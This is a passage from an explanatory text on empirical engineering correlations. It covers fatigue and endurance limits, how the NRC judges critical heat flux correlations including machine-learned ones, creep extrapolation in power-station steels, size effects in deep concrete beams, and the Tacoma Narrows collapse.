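The stress range doesn't depend on the length of the crack, so it comes out of the integral as 1/S³, which gives the slope in the code. But C and m are fitted to measurements, so the explanation rests on another empirical correlation. Paris's law also holds only for intermediate values of ΔK. At very small values a long crack doesn't grow, and near final fracture it grows faster than the law predicts. D'Antuono mentions a later equation, NASGRO, that describes both ends more realistically.

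The law is still useful to inspectors. With an m of 3 and a constant Y, the number of cycles before a crack becomes very long is inversely proportional to the square root of its current length. A 1-millimetre crack therefore takes about twice as many cycles to reach that point as a 4-millimetre crack. An inspector who can find 1-millimetre cracks can wait roughly twice as long between visits as one who can find only 4-millimetre cracks.

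CEN offers designers two approaches. Under the safe-life method, nobody needs to inspect for cracks, so safety depends entirely on the calculation. Under the damage-tolerant method, the designer chooses details in which cracks grow slowly, provides another path for the load if one member cracks, and ensures inspectors can reach the places where cracks start. The designer can then use a less cautious partial factor. Scatter in fatigue life matters less because joints that crack unusually early get repaired. This method works only if cracks take longer to become dangerous than the time between inspections.

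Full-scale tests can reveal causes of cracking that small specimens leave out. Axles often crack where the wheel presses onto them, because the two surfaces rub slightly against each other. Nippon Steel therefore tests complete axles. Bartsch and colleagues tested both full-size bolted joints and smaller pieces of those joints to see whether the results would transfer.

Even a full-scale test can overestimate fatigue life if the test part has been loaded differently from the parts in service. De Havilland loaded a section of its Comet airliner's cabin to twice its working pressure to check its strength, then pressurised it about 18,000 times before it failed. Yet in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after roughly 1,290 and 900 flights. Investigators concluded that the early high loads, which Miner's rule would have counted as damage, had delayed cracking in the test section by stretching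 the metal at points of high stress and leaving it in compression.

### The endurance limit

For a long time engineers believed that steel has an endurance limit, a stress below which it never fails however often the load repeats. In 1914 Stromeyer added such a limit to Basquin's formula:

S = b × N^a + S_e

where S_e is the limit. Waloddi Weibull, who worked on the statistics of fatigue, later doubted one part of the picture. He thought that the sharp bend, or knee, at which S-N curves seem to turn flat was an accident of large scatter and too few tests.

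For constant loading, CEN sets the fatigue limit at the strength at 5 million cycles, about 52 MPa for category 71. If a mixed load includes some cycles above that limit, the designer must also count those below it, using a shallower curve, because the larger loads can lengthen a crack until smaller ones can make it grow. The designer may ignore only the cycles below 29 MPa, the strength at 100 million cycles.

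Most laboratories traditionally stopped their tests at 10 to 100 million cycles. A test machine running at 100 cycles per second reaches 10 million in little more than a day but needs about four months to reach a billion. At 100 lorries a day, the bridge joint would take 2,700 years to reach 100 million cycles, so its designer hardly needs to consider failures beyond that point. But a shaft turning 3,000 times a minute reaches 100 million in 23 days. *Anomalies in Long-Crack Propagation at Low ΔK in Some Engineering Alloys* lists bearings, turbine blades, pumps and axles among the parts that may fail after more than 100 million cycles.

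The 2024 review *Titanium Alloy Materials with Very High Cycle Fatigue* traces systematic research on such long lives to 1983, when Naito and colleagues at the Japanese company Komatsu reported that the curve of a surface-hardened steel descended in steps, without the traditional limit. A Swiss group found a second step in a titanium alloy after a billion cycles. Researchers then increasingly used ultrasonic machines, which load a specimen 20,000 times a second and reach a billion cycles in a day. The French engineer Claude Bathias stated his conclusion in the title of a paper, *There is no infinite fatigue life in metallic materials* (Bathias, 1999).

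The evidence is clearest for very strong steels. Furuya, Hirukawa and Takeuchi (2019), in *Gigacycle fatigue in high strength steels*, report that steels with a tensile strength above about 1,200 MPa continue to fail after 10 million cycles. Cracks start at the surface at shorter lives, but at longer lives most start inside the metal, at inclusions (small particles of foreign material). Furuya and colleagues explain this with two S-N curves, one for each kind of failure. The surface curve flattens, but the internal curve keeps falling and eventually drops below it, so tests that stop at 10 million cycles may show only the surface curve. They also ran ordinary machines for three years, up to 10 billion cycles, to check that the high speed of ultrasonic tests had not caused the effect, and the results agreed well with the ultrasonic ones.

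Conventional steels are a harder case. Furuya and colleagues still see a clear limit in them at around half the tensile strength, and one specimen of S275 structural steel survived 10 billion cycles at 340 MPa. But Wang, Wagner and Bathias (2013), in *Is There a Threshold for PSB Formation in Iron*, report that even soft, nearly pure iron can fail after a billion cycles at a stress well below the one at which it starts to deform permanently. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *The Fatigue Behaviors of a Medium-Carbon Pearlitic Wheel-Steel with Elongated Sulfides*, found clear limits in a railway wheel steel up to a billion cycles, but these were 400 to 410 MPa in rotating-bending tests and only 260 to 270 MPa in ultrasonic ones. Part of the reason is probably that bending puts only the outer layer under full stress, while the ultrasonic machine loaded the whole cross-section and therefore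 stressed more flaws.

No test can show that a part will last forever, and how much strength a material loses over very long lives matters more to a designer than whether the loss ever stops. Bathias (2000) found that between a million and a billion cycles, steels lose about 10 per cent of their strength, and aluminium and nickel alloys about 30 per cent. A designer who took a steel's strength at a million cycles as its endurance limit could be wrong about its life by a factor of a thousand, but lowering the stress by a tenth would correct the mistake. That reduction would not be enough for aluminium. When a part is also under steady tension, engineers commonly use a straight-line rule, the modified Goodman line, to reduce the permitted vibration. The rule works for a common titanium alloy at 10 million cycles, but Furuya and colleagues show that at a billion cycles the alloy's real strength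 is lower than the line predicts.

Researchers don't agree on the mechanism behind these late failures. Mughrabi and Antolovich (2016), in *A tribute to Claude Bathias*, credit Bathias with verifying that most of a very long life passes before a crack begins to grow. But Furuya and colleagues think that slow crack growth controls the life. They changed the load at intervals to leave marks inside specimens, and found that small internal cracks grew on average by much less than the spacing between atoms per cycle. Models don't settle whether a limit exists either. In the fibre bundle model of Kun and colleagues, a limit appears because small damage heals. In *Fatigue crack growth without plasticity under cyclically reversed shear* (2026), it appears without healing, because below a certain strain the reversed load stops breaking new bonds.

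Design codes have changed cautiously. For parts with very long lives, the International Institute of Welding recommends replacing the flat part of the curve with a line that drops by about 10 per cent in strength for every tenfold increase in cycles. The newer edition of the steel code, DIN's *Eurocode 3* (2025), still relies on stress-based methods. For high-strength steels, Furuya and colleagues would abandon the ordinary S-N curve because it changes with the size of the specimen. In one spring steel, specimens 7 millimetres thick were distinctly weaker than those 3 millimetres thick, because a larger piece of metal is more likely to contain a large inclusion. They propose estimating the size of the largest inclusion in the real part and using it to predict the part's strength. Statistical methods already estimate inclusion size well, but the strength formula still needs work at a billion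 cycles.

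## How does a regulator decide that an unexplained correlation can be trusted?

Inspectors can often find a fatigue crack before it becomes dangerous, but boiling can stop cooling nuclear fuel effectively in about a second, so a reactor's operator has to use calculations to avoid that failure. The calculations rely on a fitted correlation, and a regulator has to decide whether to accept that correlation.

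### When boiling fails

Nuclear fuel sits in thin metal tubes, called cladding, with water flowing past them. In a pressurised-water reactor, small bubbles form on the hottest cladding and break away, and cooler water takes their place. This process, nucleate boiling, removes heat very well. But if the heat flux (the heat leaving each square metre of surface per second) reaches a limit called the critical heat flux, vapour covers the surface and keeps the water away. The fuel keeps producing heat at the same rate, so the cladding becomes much hotter and may weaken or melt. In a boiling-water reactor, the usual danger is dryout, in which the thin film of water on the cladding disappears.

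The vapour layer probably forms because bubbles crowd together at the surface, but engineers don't fully understand the process and can't derive the critical heat flux from it. They use correlations with five to ten input variables, such as the pressure, the mass flux (the mass of water flowing through each square metre per second) and the quality (roughly, the fraction of the flow that is steam).

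*Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (NUREG/KM-0013), by Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues (2019), describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges these correlations. It draws on about 40 years of reviews by NRC staff. The report is a draft for public comment, and the NRC's page for it listed no final version when last updated in March 2021.

### Tests on heated bundles

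To measure the critical heat flux, engineers build a copy of part of a fuel assembly and heat its rods electrically. A full assembly for a pressurised-water reactor may have 17 rows of 17 rods and would need too much power, so they usually test a 5 by 5 or 6 by 6 bundle. A 4 by 4 bundle is too small because the unheated wall around it affects even the middle.

The engineer sets the pressure, flow and temperature of the incoming water, then slowly raises the power. Thermocouples inside the rods record the temperature. When a reading jumps, typically by 11 to 28 °C in less than a second, she writes down the conditions and cuts the power. She must also know how much heat escapes through the walls of the test section. If 2 per cent escapes and she ignores it, her critical heat flux will be 2 per cent too high, an unsafe error.

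The grids that hold the rods apart carry small vanes that stir the water. Kaizer and colleagues think the grid design arguably affects the result more than any input variable does. The computer programs that use the correlation don't simulate the vanes directly, so the fitted coefficients have to include their effect. For pressurised-water reactors, the NRC has therefore usually wanted tests with the same grid design as the real fuel, apart from the number of rods. This is one reason there are so many correlations. The draft lists 22 industry reports on them for pressurised-water reactors alone, from 1970 to 2016.

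A correlation needs the conditions at each point in the bundle, which nobody can measure directly. A computer program calculates them for the subchannels, the spaces between the rods. A bundle of 5 by 5 has 36 subchannels, and if the program divides each into 48 heights, the correlation gives 1,728 predictions. At each point the program then calculates the departure from nucleate boiling ratio, or DNBR:

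DNBR = predicted critical heat flux / actual heat flux

If the correlation predicts failure at 2.4 megawatts per square metre at some point and the actual flux there is 1.5, the ratio is 1.6. A ratio of 1 means that the correlation predicts failure. Safety analysts use the lowest of the 1,728 ratios, which belongs to the point closest to failure.

When an engineer compares a test measurement with a prediction, Kaizer and colleagues advise taking the prediction from the point with the lowest DNBR, even though the thermocouples show roughly where boiling failed. A safety analyst would use the lowest-DNBR point for a reactor, where nobody would know the place of failure in advance. The engineer then measures the error of the whole procedure, including the computer program, so she has to repeat the comparison if she later changes the program.

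### What the NRC looks for

Kaizer and colleagues start from the goal that the correlation can be trusted and divide it into three: the experimental data are appropriate, the correlation was generated logically, and the validation is sufficient. They divide these goals further until they reach 34 statements that evidence can support directly, and they rank the possible evidence for each. For example, a written description of the test facility is the lower level of evidence that the assessor understands it, and a description plus a visit is the higher. Trust is a yes-or-no decision about a particular use, so evidence that is good enough for a homework problem may be too weak for a reactor.

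Explanation has a small place in this scheme. One of the statements is that the correlation contains all the necessary variables. The best evidence for this would be a demonstration from first principles, but Kaizer and colleagues know of no complete one. The NRC has usually accepted the variables that earlier correlations used, so an important variable may still be missing, which is the problem Prandtl's wire revealed. Tests on a near-copy of the fuel reduce this danger, because an omitted variable will probably have about the same value in the test as in the reactor.

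They say an engineer could arguably guess both the form of a correlation and its coefficients. They would see no reason to reject the result if it had been properly validated, behaved in a physically reasonable way over its intended range and had a measured uncertainty. This is because they give no correlation credit for predicting anything beyond what the validation data have shown, even if its form comes partly from physics, so nobody should use it outside the range of those data.

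Physical knowledge still limits which correlations are acceptable, because the condition about reasonable behaviour excludes negative heat fluxes and sudden jumps between data points. Developers often accept a larger average error to get a trend right. A guessed correlation must also be tested against data that played no part in choosing it. If an engineer made a thousand guesses and kept the one that best matched the validation data, she would have fitted the correlation to those data.

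Developers therefore keep some measurements out of the fit. According to the draft, the NRC has most commonly accepted fitting to 70 or 80 per cent of the data and validating against the rest. Using the same data for both makes the correlation look better than it is, and correcting for this can raise the uncertainty by 2 to 3 per cent. The draft is not quite consistent about past practice, though. Elsewhere it reports that developers most commonly used 80 to 100 per cent of the data for fitting, so some approved correlations probably had no independent validation data.

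### Gaps inside the stated limits

The application domain of a correlation usually consists of a minimum and a maximum for each input variable. A computer can check these limits easily, but they can include conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose an engineer tests low flows at 100 bar and high flows at 160 bar. The limits then allow a high flow at 100 bar, because each value lies within its own range, although she has no data for that combination.

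Kaizer and colleagues distinguish six kinds of region:

| Region | Data | Use of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | Inside the region and all around it | Justified |
| Localised hole | Little or none inside, but data all around | Usually justified if the hole is small |
| Edge | Little or none inside, with data on some sides | Reasonable near the data, but not far away without other evidence |
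| Isolated known unknown | None nearby, but engineers know that the prediction is cautious | Justified for that reason |
| Isolated region | None nearby, and nobody knows how the correlation behaves | Unjustified, but the stated limits allow it |
| Outside region | Beyond the stated limits | The program flags an error |

Very low flow is an example of an isolated known unknown. Developers often make a correlation predict a critical heat flux of zero at zero flow. Even still water can remove a good deal of heat by boiling, so the prediction is far too low and therefore safe.

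An isolated region is more dangerous, and extra variables make the problem worse. An ellipse that touches all four sides of a rectangle fills 79 per cent of it, but the corresponding shape in six dimensions fills only 8 per cent of its box. If the data filled only that shape, 92 per cent of the permitted domain would contain no data. One engineer quoted by Kaizer and colleagues called the region where a correlation is really useful a "hyper-jelly bean". The correlation's developers tend to know where that region lies, but a new user may see only the limits of the permitted domain.

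The NRC has usually accepted plots of two variables at a time that show both the test points and the expected reactor conditions. Covering every pair of six variables takes 15 plots. These reveal the missing high-flow data at 100 bar, but a gap that involves three variables together can still go unnoticed. There is also no exact rule for how many points are enough. Assessors generally compare the density of the data with that of correlations the NRC has already approved, so the comparison is only as reliable as those earlier decisions.

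The NRC has mostly wanted the program to report an error when a correlation is used outside its limits, and in some cases to stop. The drag formula for a sphere came with no warning about use outside its limits.

One possible extension of the range, from steady conditions to rapid changes, receives less scrutiny. Engineers fit most of these correlations to steady tests, in which they raise the power slowly, but apply them to disturbances in which the flow or power may change quickly. They assume that the predictions are then either accurate or too cautious, and tests have generally supported this. Such tests are very difficult on bundles for pressurised-water reactors, however, and the NRC has often accepted little or no experimental evidence for those bundles.

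### The 95/95 limit

If a correlation is right on average, a rod with a DNBR of exactly 1 has about an even chance of reaching the critical heat flux, so the permitted ratio has to be higher. For pressurised-water reactors, the NRC's usual criterion is a 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence, that the hottest rod will not reach the critical heat flux during normal operation or expected disturbances. The probability allows for scatter in the results, and the confidence allows for the chance that a limited set of tests gave overly favourable results.

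The calculation resembles the one for a characteristic fatigue strength. For each validation test, the engineer divides the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. If the ratios have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the 95/95 value is

L = μ − kσ

where the tolerance factor k again depends on the number of tests. Suppose she has 100 tests with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The factor is then 1.93:

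L = 1.0 − 1.93 × 0.08 = 0.846

DNBR limit = 1/0.846 = 1.18

Developers usually round the limit up, in this case from 1.183 to 1.19. Where the correlation predicts a critical heat flux of 2.4 megawatts per square metre, the actual flux can be at most about 2.0 under this limit. Reaching the critical heat flux does not always damage the fuel, which adds some further protection.

With only ten tests and the same scatter, k would be 2.91 and the limit 1.30. With unlimited tests, the limit would be 1.15. A developer who tests more can therefore let the reactor run at higher power.

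The factor of 1.93 is valid only if the ratios are normally distributed. If they aren't, the engineer can use a method that assumes no particular distribution. With 59 tests, for example, she can take the lowest ratio as her 95/95 value, because the chance that none of the 59 falls in the worst 5 per cent of cases is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent.

Both methods also assume that the tests are samples from one population, so that the error behaves the same way throughout the domain. That is a strong assumption, because a single correlation has to cover several boiling regimes in the same core. Kaizer and colleagues concede that the error probably varies. They advise the engineer to compare groups of tests, such as those with different patterns of heating along the rods, and to set the limit from the worst group if the groups differ. But she can't simply compare every possible group, because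 making 14 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance level gives her a better than even chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist.

### Unsafe regions behind a good average

Kaizer (2015) showed that the usual checks can miss a region in which a correlation is unsafe. He deliberately put such a region into a correlation for critical heat flux, and the methods that reviewers relied on at the time did not detect it. He was able to find it with a new method that involved analyzing several variables together.

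Suppose, for example, that 95 of the 100 tests have a mean ratio of 1.01, and that the other five, all at low pressure and high flow, have a mean of 0.82. The standard deviation within each group is 0.07. The overall mean is still 1.00 and the standard deviation about 0.08, so the engineer again arrives at a limit of 1.19. A rod at that limit has a less than 1 per cent chance of reaching the critical heat flux in most of the domain, but about a 60 per cent chance at low pressure and high flow.

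For a long time reviewers looked for such trouble by plotting the ratios against one variable at a time, but these plots may not show a trend. The plot against pressure mixes the five bad points with good ones from tests at low pressure and low flow, and the plot against flow mixes them with good ones from tests at high pressure and high flow.

Kaizer planted his unsafe region himself, so his experiment could not show how common such regions are. The 2019 draft, of which he is the lead author, reports that later reviews using his method had revealed several unsafe regions that needed further analysis or testing. The method handles only three variables at once, usually pressure, mass flux and quality, and it can't prove that no unsafe region remains. When an assessor finds an unsafe region, the developer has to increase the uncertainty there.

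### Correlations from machine learning

Engineers now also fit critical heat flux with neural networks and other machine learning methods. A subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is trying to write a credibility framework for machine-learned models in general. One difficulty, according to *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, is that a single framework would have to cover many fields.

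The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency organised an international comparison of models that predict critical heat flux. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 50 models from about 30 institutions. The participants trained them on 24,579 measurements in uniformly heated tubes, collected over 60 years. The organisers then tested the models on 560 measurements the participants had not seen and compared them with a standard lookup table, which works much like Bossut's tables for water pipes but interpolates between entries.

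The models did well on unseen data within the range of the training data, even though most had more parameters than there were measurements and might have overfit. The best had a third to a half of the lookup table's error there. The models were much less accurate for tubes wider than any in the training data, although the best still did better than the table.

The organisers also asked for predictions in which one variable changed while the others stayed fixed. The models' predictions mostly agreed where there were data but differed widely where there were none, even inside the range of the database. An engineer can therefore use disagreement between models to find gaps in the data that the stated limits don't show. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, since models trained on the same data may share the same error.

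Le Corre and colleagues also considered all five input variables together, as Kaizer and colleagues had wanted in 2019. They took the smallest convex shape that contained the training data and counted a new point as extrapolation if the shape had to grow to include it. The shape excludes the empty corners of the box, but a new point in a hole in the middle of the data would still count as interpolation.

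In a reactor's rod bundles, water can cross from one subchannel to the next. Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, tested whether models trained only on tubes would work in such bundles. They left out the heated length, which nearly all the models in the international comparison had used, because it improves predictions in a single tube but can make them less accurate when water mixes between subchannels. Their best model in bundles was a neural network trained to correct the lookup table. Its average error was 11.6 per cent on tubes outside its training data.

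The new model predicted the critical heat flux in eight tests on 5 by 5 rod bundles with a reported mean error of 1.3 per cent, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in that average. The average size of the error was about 6.4 per cent, and two tests had errors of +13.5 and −14.8 per cent. The model was still much more accurate than W-3, an older correlation made for rod bundles, which was wrong by 25 per cent on average. But W-3 predicted too low a critical heat flux in all eight tests, which is the safe direction, while the new model predicted too high a value in six.

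An overestimate doesn't rule a model out, because the 95/95 limit can allow for it. The eight results give measured-to-predicted ratios with a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.088. For eight tests, k is 3.19, which gives a DNBR limit of about 1.40. With the same mean and scatter in 100 tests, the limit would be about 1.21.

Even 1.40 may be too low for a real reactor. All eight tests used nearly the same bundle, with uniform heating along the rods, a pattern that Kaizer and colleagues say does not occur in reactors. Furlong and colleagues also took each prediction at the height where boiling had failed in the test. Their computer program's coefficient for the mixing of water between subchannels came from an earlier study, which had optimised it for these same bundles. Other values can change the predicted critical heat flux by more than 50 per cent, so the good result may be due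 as much to that coefficient as to the neural network.

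## Why do correlations fail outside the range in which they were fitted?

The NRC gives a boiling correlation no credit beyond its data, but power station designers can't follow that rule for steam pipes, which must last for decades, because they can't wait that long for test results. Designers of very deep beams and very long bridges also have to extrapolate, from tests at smaller scales. Extrapolation sometimes works, and it very nearly did for Prandtl's law of pipe friction. It failed for hot steel, deep concrete beams and the Tacoma Narrows bridge, for a different reason each time.

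### Hot steel over decades

At 600 °C, steel slowly stretches under a load that it could carry indefinitely when cold. This stretching, called creep, eventually breaks the metal. To measure it, engineers hang a constant load on a specimen in a furnace. Boiler designers start from the 100,000-hour rupture strength, the stress at which an average specimen breaks after 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. Few tests run that long, so engineers test at higher temperatures, where creep is faster, and calculate how long the specimen would have lasted at the boiler's temperature.

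The usual tool for this is the Larson–Miller parameter, which dates from the early 1950s. Evans (2023), in *An estimation method (LOESS) for dealing with the imperfections*, traces its form to the Arrhenius relation, in which a process speeds up exponentially as the temperature rises. If creep follows that relation, a specimen's life t is

t = A × exp(Q/RT)

where T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and Q is the activation energy, roughly the energy barrier that atoms must cross for the metal to creep. Larson and Miller assumed that Q depends on the stress and that A is constant. Taking logarithms to base 10 and writing −C for log A gives

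T × (C + log t) = P

where P depends only on the stress. A short test at a high temperature and a long one at a lower temperature have the same P if the stress is the same. The engineer can therefore plot stress against P for all her tests, fit one curve, and read off the life at any temperature.

The predicted life depends heavily on C, which she also has to fit. C is often about 20. Yaguchi, Kanai and Tamura (2025), in *Temperature dependence of creep rupture life of long-term serviced Grade 91 steel*, give the example of a specimen that breaks after 10,000 hours at 650 °C, or 923 kelvin. With a C of 20, P is 923 × 24, or about 22,150. At 600 °C, or 873 kelvin, the same P gives a log t of about 5.37, so the specimen would last about 240,000 hours. With a C of 10 it would last about 60,000 hours, and with a C of 30, about 890,000.

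Grade 91 and Grade 92 are chromium steels that modern power stations use for steam at around 600 °C. The European Creep Collaborative Committee (ECCC) collects the test results and publishes strengths for designers. Cipolla and Gabrel report in *New Creep Rupture Assessment of Grade 91* that in 1999 ECCC estimated the 100,000-hour strength of Grade 92 at 600 °C to be 123 MPa, based on 4.2 million hours of testing. By 2005 ECCC had almost 9 million hours of testing and lowered the estimate to 113 MPa.

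For Grade 91, ECCC published a strength of 94 MPa in 1995, when most of its tests were shorter than 50,000 hours. Ten years later, seven tests had run longer than 100,000 hours, and the new results were beginning to deviate from the old curve. Two laboratories then assessed the enlarged data separately, fitting a total of three formulas. The table gives the strengths at 600 °C in megapascals.

| Life in hours | 1995 assessment | Larson–Miller | Mendelson–Roberts–Manson | Minimum Commitment |
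|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 123 | 120 | 117 | 116 |
| 30,000 | 108 | 107 | 101 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 84 |
| 200,000 | 86 | 86 | 77 | 76 |

The three new fits lie within about 3 per cent of one another at 10,000 hours, but at 100,000 hours the highest is 12 per cent above the lowest. The data barely constrain the fits at such long times, because 524 of the 706 specimens that had broken at 600 °C broke within 10,000 hours and only two lasted more than 70,000. A formula can match nearly all of these points and still be wrong about the last few. Cipolla and Gabrel preferred the two lower results and called the Larson–Miller one a "dangerous overestimation", since that fit could not bend sharply enough between high and low stresses.

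The difference is larger when expressed as time. If the Mendelson–Roberts–Manson fit is right, steel under 94 MPa breaks after roughly 50,000 hours on average, half the intended life. Sawada (2026), in *Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure*, explains that designers keep a margin by shifting the curve towards shorter lives by 1.65 times the standard error of log t, as fatigue engineers do. This margin allows for scatter around the curve, but not for an error in the position of the curve itself, which was the problem here.

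### What changes inside the steel

Grade 91 steel gets its strength from a fine internal structure, tempered martensite, and from tiny particles that obstruct deformation. According to Sawada, this structure softens evenly during creep at high stress. At low stress it softens first near the boundaries of the original grains, which leaves weak zones where deformation can concentrate. The particles also coarsen over the years, and a new compound, the Z phase, can form and use up the finest of them. Short tests at high stress end before these changes have gone very far, so the steel they test has a different structure from the steel in an old pipe.

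An older steel that Sawada discusses, with 2.25 per cent chromium, shows that short tests can mislead. One heat treatment gives it a martensitic structure and another gives it a softer mixture of ferrite and pearlite. At 550 °C the martensitic version is far stronger in short tests, but in long tests the two are equally strong because both structures have by then turned into plain ferrite. An engineer who tested them for only a few months would not see the advantage disappear.

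Metallurgists still can't predict the decline of a particular batch from these processes. *Creep rupture strength and ductility of Gr. 92 steel* (Komai, Arisue and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 batches of Grade 92, mainly at 600 °C. The batches differed most after 10,000 hours. Komai and colleagues expected batches with more chromium to be weaker, because chromium promotes the Z phase, but saw no such effect in the range they tested. The long-term decline was larger in batches that started out harder and with smaller grains.

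One response is to fit each regime separately. *Creep data sheet for 9Cr-1Mo-V-Nb steel tubes, plates and pipe* (Kimura, Taniuchi and colleagues, 2025) divides 452 rupture results from 11 batches of Grade 91 at half the stress that causes a permanent strain of 0.2 per cent, which is about where the steel stops behaving elastically. Fits to all the data gave a rupture strength of 83 to 87 MPa at 600 °C and 100,000 hours, and predicted lives that were too long for the longest tests. The divided fit gave 78 MPa. Its standard error in the low-stress part corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in life, compared with about 1.9 or more for the undivided fits.

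The 78 MPa isn't directly comparable with ECCC's 94, since the steel came from different batches, but the revisions have all been downward. Yaguchi and colleagues recount that Japanese power stations had unexpected steam leaks at welded joints, in one case after about 65,000 hours in Grade 91 piping. Since 2005 Japanese institutes and companies have reassessed such steels about every five years, lowering the strengths each time. Kimura and Yaguchi, in *Revision of Long-Term Creep Strength Evaluation of Base Metal*, describe a further reduction for Grade 91 pipe from the 2015 values, even though the earlier assessment had divided the data by stress.

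### How far to extrapolate in time

Creep specialists customarily extrapolate to no more than about three times the length of their longest tests. ECCC's 1995 figure was a modest extension by that standard, since 100,000 hours is only twice 50,000. It was still about 10 per cent too high according to the two formulas that Cipolla and Gabrel trusted. The custom limits how far a curve can go wrong beyond the data, but an engineer can't use it to predict whether the steel is about to change.

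Some researchers claim to extrapolate much further. In *A new approach to creep data assessment*, Hurst, Wilshire and Scharning (2009) divide the stress by the steel's tensile strength at the same temperature, which brings results from different batches closer together. They report that tests of up to 5,000 hours gave reasonable estimates of 100,000-hour strength for Grade 92, a 20-fold extrapolation, but say that the method still needed validation. In practice, as Evans points out, its users fit two or more straight lines, one for each creep mechanism, so they have to know where one mechanism replaces another.

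Evans tried to avoid such abrupt switches. For the 2.25 per cent chromium steel, he refitted the formula at each stress and gave most weight to nearby results. Using only tests shorter than 10,000 hours, he predicted lives close to operating conditions much more accurately than the standard formulas did. The result is promising, but he tested the method on a single batch, whose long-term behaviour was already on record.

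Extrapolation seems to be easier with old steel. Yaguchi and colleagues cut specimens from pipes that had been in service for up to 148,000 hours. They fitted curves to tests lasting only a few hundred hours, and the curves agreed reasonably well with new results at service temperature and stress. The variation they saw in C would change the predicted life by a factor between 0.75 and 1.45. The logarithm of the life was also linear in 1/T, which they note isn't true of new Grade 91. A likely reason is that much of the slow internal change had already happened in the power station, so the short tests began in the regime relevant to long service.

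### Deep concrete beams

A concrete beam can fail in shear when a diagonal crack runs through it near a support. Steel loops called stirrups hold such a crack together, but builders often leave them out of thick slabs. For decades the simplest rule of the American Concrete Institute (ACI) gave the shear stress that the concrete could carry as

v = 2√f

where f is the compressive strength of the concrete and both are in pounds per square inch. Concrete with a strength of 4,000 could thus carry a shear stress of 126, whatever the depth of the beam.

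Engineers had fitted the rule mainly to beams small enough to make and break easily in a laboratory, most of them well under a metre deep. *Shear database for reinforced concrete members without shear reinforcement* (2003) compares a large collection of tests with the ACI rules and finds that the rules become increasingly unsafe as members get larger and contain less steel.

Zdeněk Bažant of Northwestern University had proposed a law for this size effect in 1984. It follows from the energy needed to extend a crack. Each square metre of new crack uses up a fixed amount of energy, G, which comes from the stressed concrete on either side as it relaxes. The longer the crack, the wider the zone that relaxes. The energy released per square metre of new crack is therefore about

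(v²/2E) × (w + ka)

where E is the stiffness of the concrete, a is the length of the crack, w is the width of the band in which the concrete breaks up, and k is a constant. The beam fails when this equals G. In beams of similar shape, the crack at failure is proportional to the depth d, which gives

v = v₀ / √(1 + d/d₀)

Here v₀ and d₀ are constants that engineers fit to tests. In shallow beams w dominates and the stress at failure hardly depends on depth, but in very deep beams this stress falls as one over the square root of the depth.

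Dimensional analysis gives another way to describe the omission. Strength and stiffness have the same units, so no combination of them is a length, and an analysis that includes only these two material properties predicts no effect of size. If an engineer adds the fracture energy G, the ratio EG/(tensile strength)², where E is the stiffness, is a length of about 0.3 metres for ordinary concrete. Dividing the beam's depth by that length gives a new dimensionless group, which would look like a constant in a series of tests on beams of nearly the same depth.

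As Kuchma, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Development of One-Way Shear Design Provisions of ACI 318-19 for Reinforced Concrete*, explain, ACI replaced its earlier formulas for the concrete's contribution with one that includes the depth and the amount of steel along the member. The factor for depth, which applies to members without enough stirrups and has an upper limit of 1, is

√(2 / (1 + d/10))

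with d in inches. This is Bažant's law with a d₀ of 10 inches. It equals 1 at a depth of 10 inches and about 0.53 at 60 inches. The new formula also replaces the 2 in the old rule with 8 times the cube root of the steel ratio. For a slab 60 inches deep with half a per cent of steel, made of the same concrete as before, it allows a stress of only 46 pounds per square inch, little more than a third of the old value. STRUCTURE magazine (2019) calls the change timely, because more large buildings now rest their upper floors on thick slabs.

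Bažant's size effect law took a long time to be adopted, and Northwestern Engineering's *After a 35-Year Push, Bažant's Size Effect Law Adopted* describes him as having long been its only proponent. Before 1984, the only known explanation of a size effect on strength was Weibull's statistical one, that a larger piece is more likely to contain a weak spot. Bažant argued that this explanation did not apply here.

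By the time ACI acted, engineers mostly agreed that strength falls with depth but disagreed about the formula. In the Japanese code, for example, the stress is inversely proportional to the fourth root of depth. Increasing the depth from 10 to 60 inches therefore multiplies the stress by 0.64, compared with 0.53 under ACI's formula. At 160 inches, or about four metres, the factors are 0.50 and 0.34, and very few tests at such depths are available to show which is more accurate.

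Beams outside the fitted range are easier to simulate than to test. *Size Effect of Slender and Thick Reinforced Concrete Members Without Transverse Reinforcement* reports simulations of beams from one to four metres deep, and Bažant's law fits the results very well. This support is weaker than it sounds, because a simulation that assumes cracking takes energy would probably show this kind of size effect anyway.

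### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

The Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its main span was 2,800 feet long, but the deck was only 39 feet wide, with solid girders 8 feet deep along its edges. The designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading authority on suspension bridges. His calculations showed that the cables take up much of the sideways force of the wind, so the deck could be slimmer than earlier engineers had thought.

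These calculations treated the wind as a steady push. The designer multiplied a wind pressure by the exposed area and checked that the bridge could resist the force. By that measure the bridge was safe in winds more than twice as strong as the one that destroyed it, and nobody has had reason to doubt the arithmetic. But the wind made the deck twist back and forth until the hangers and then the deck gave way, rather than pushing the bridge over.

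A simple equation for the angle of twist θ shows what the rules left out:

d²θ/dt² + 2ω(ζ − z) dθ/dt + ω²θ = 0

Here ω is the natural frequency of twisting in radians per second, and ζ is the damping of the structure, which removes energy from the motion. The term z is the effect of air flowing past the moving deck, and depends on the wind speed and the deck's shape. Twisting dies away while z is smaller than ζ, but once z is larger, each twist draws more energy from the wind than the structure loses, and the motion grows. If z exceeds ζ by only 0.01, for example, the angle increases by about 6.5 per cent per cycle and doubles in 11 cycles. The deck twisted about 12 times a minute, so the angle would have doubled in less than a minute.

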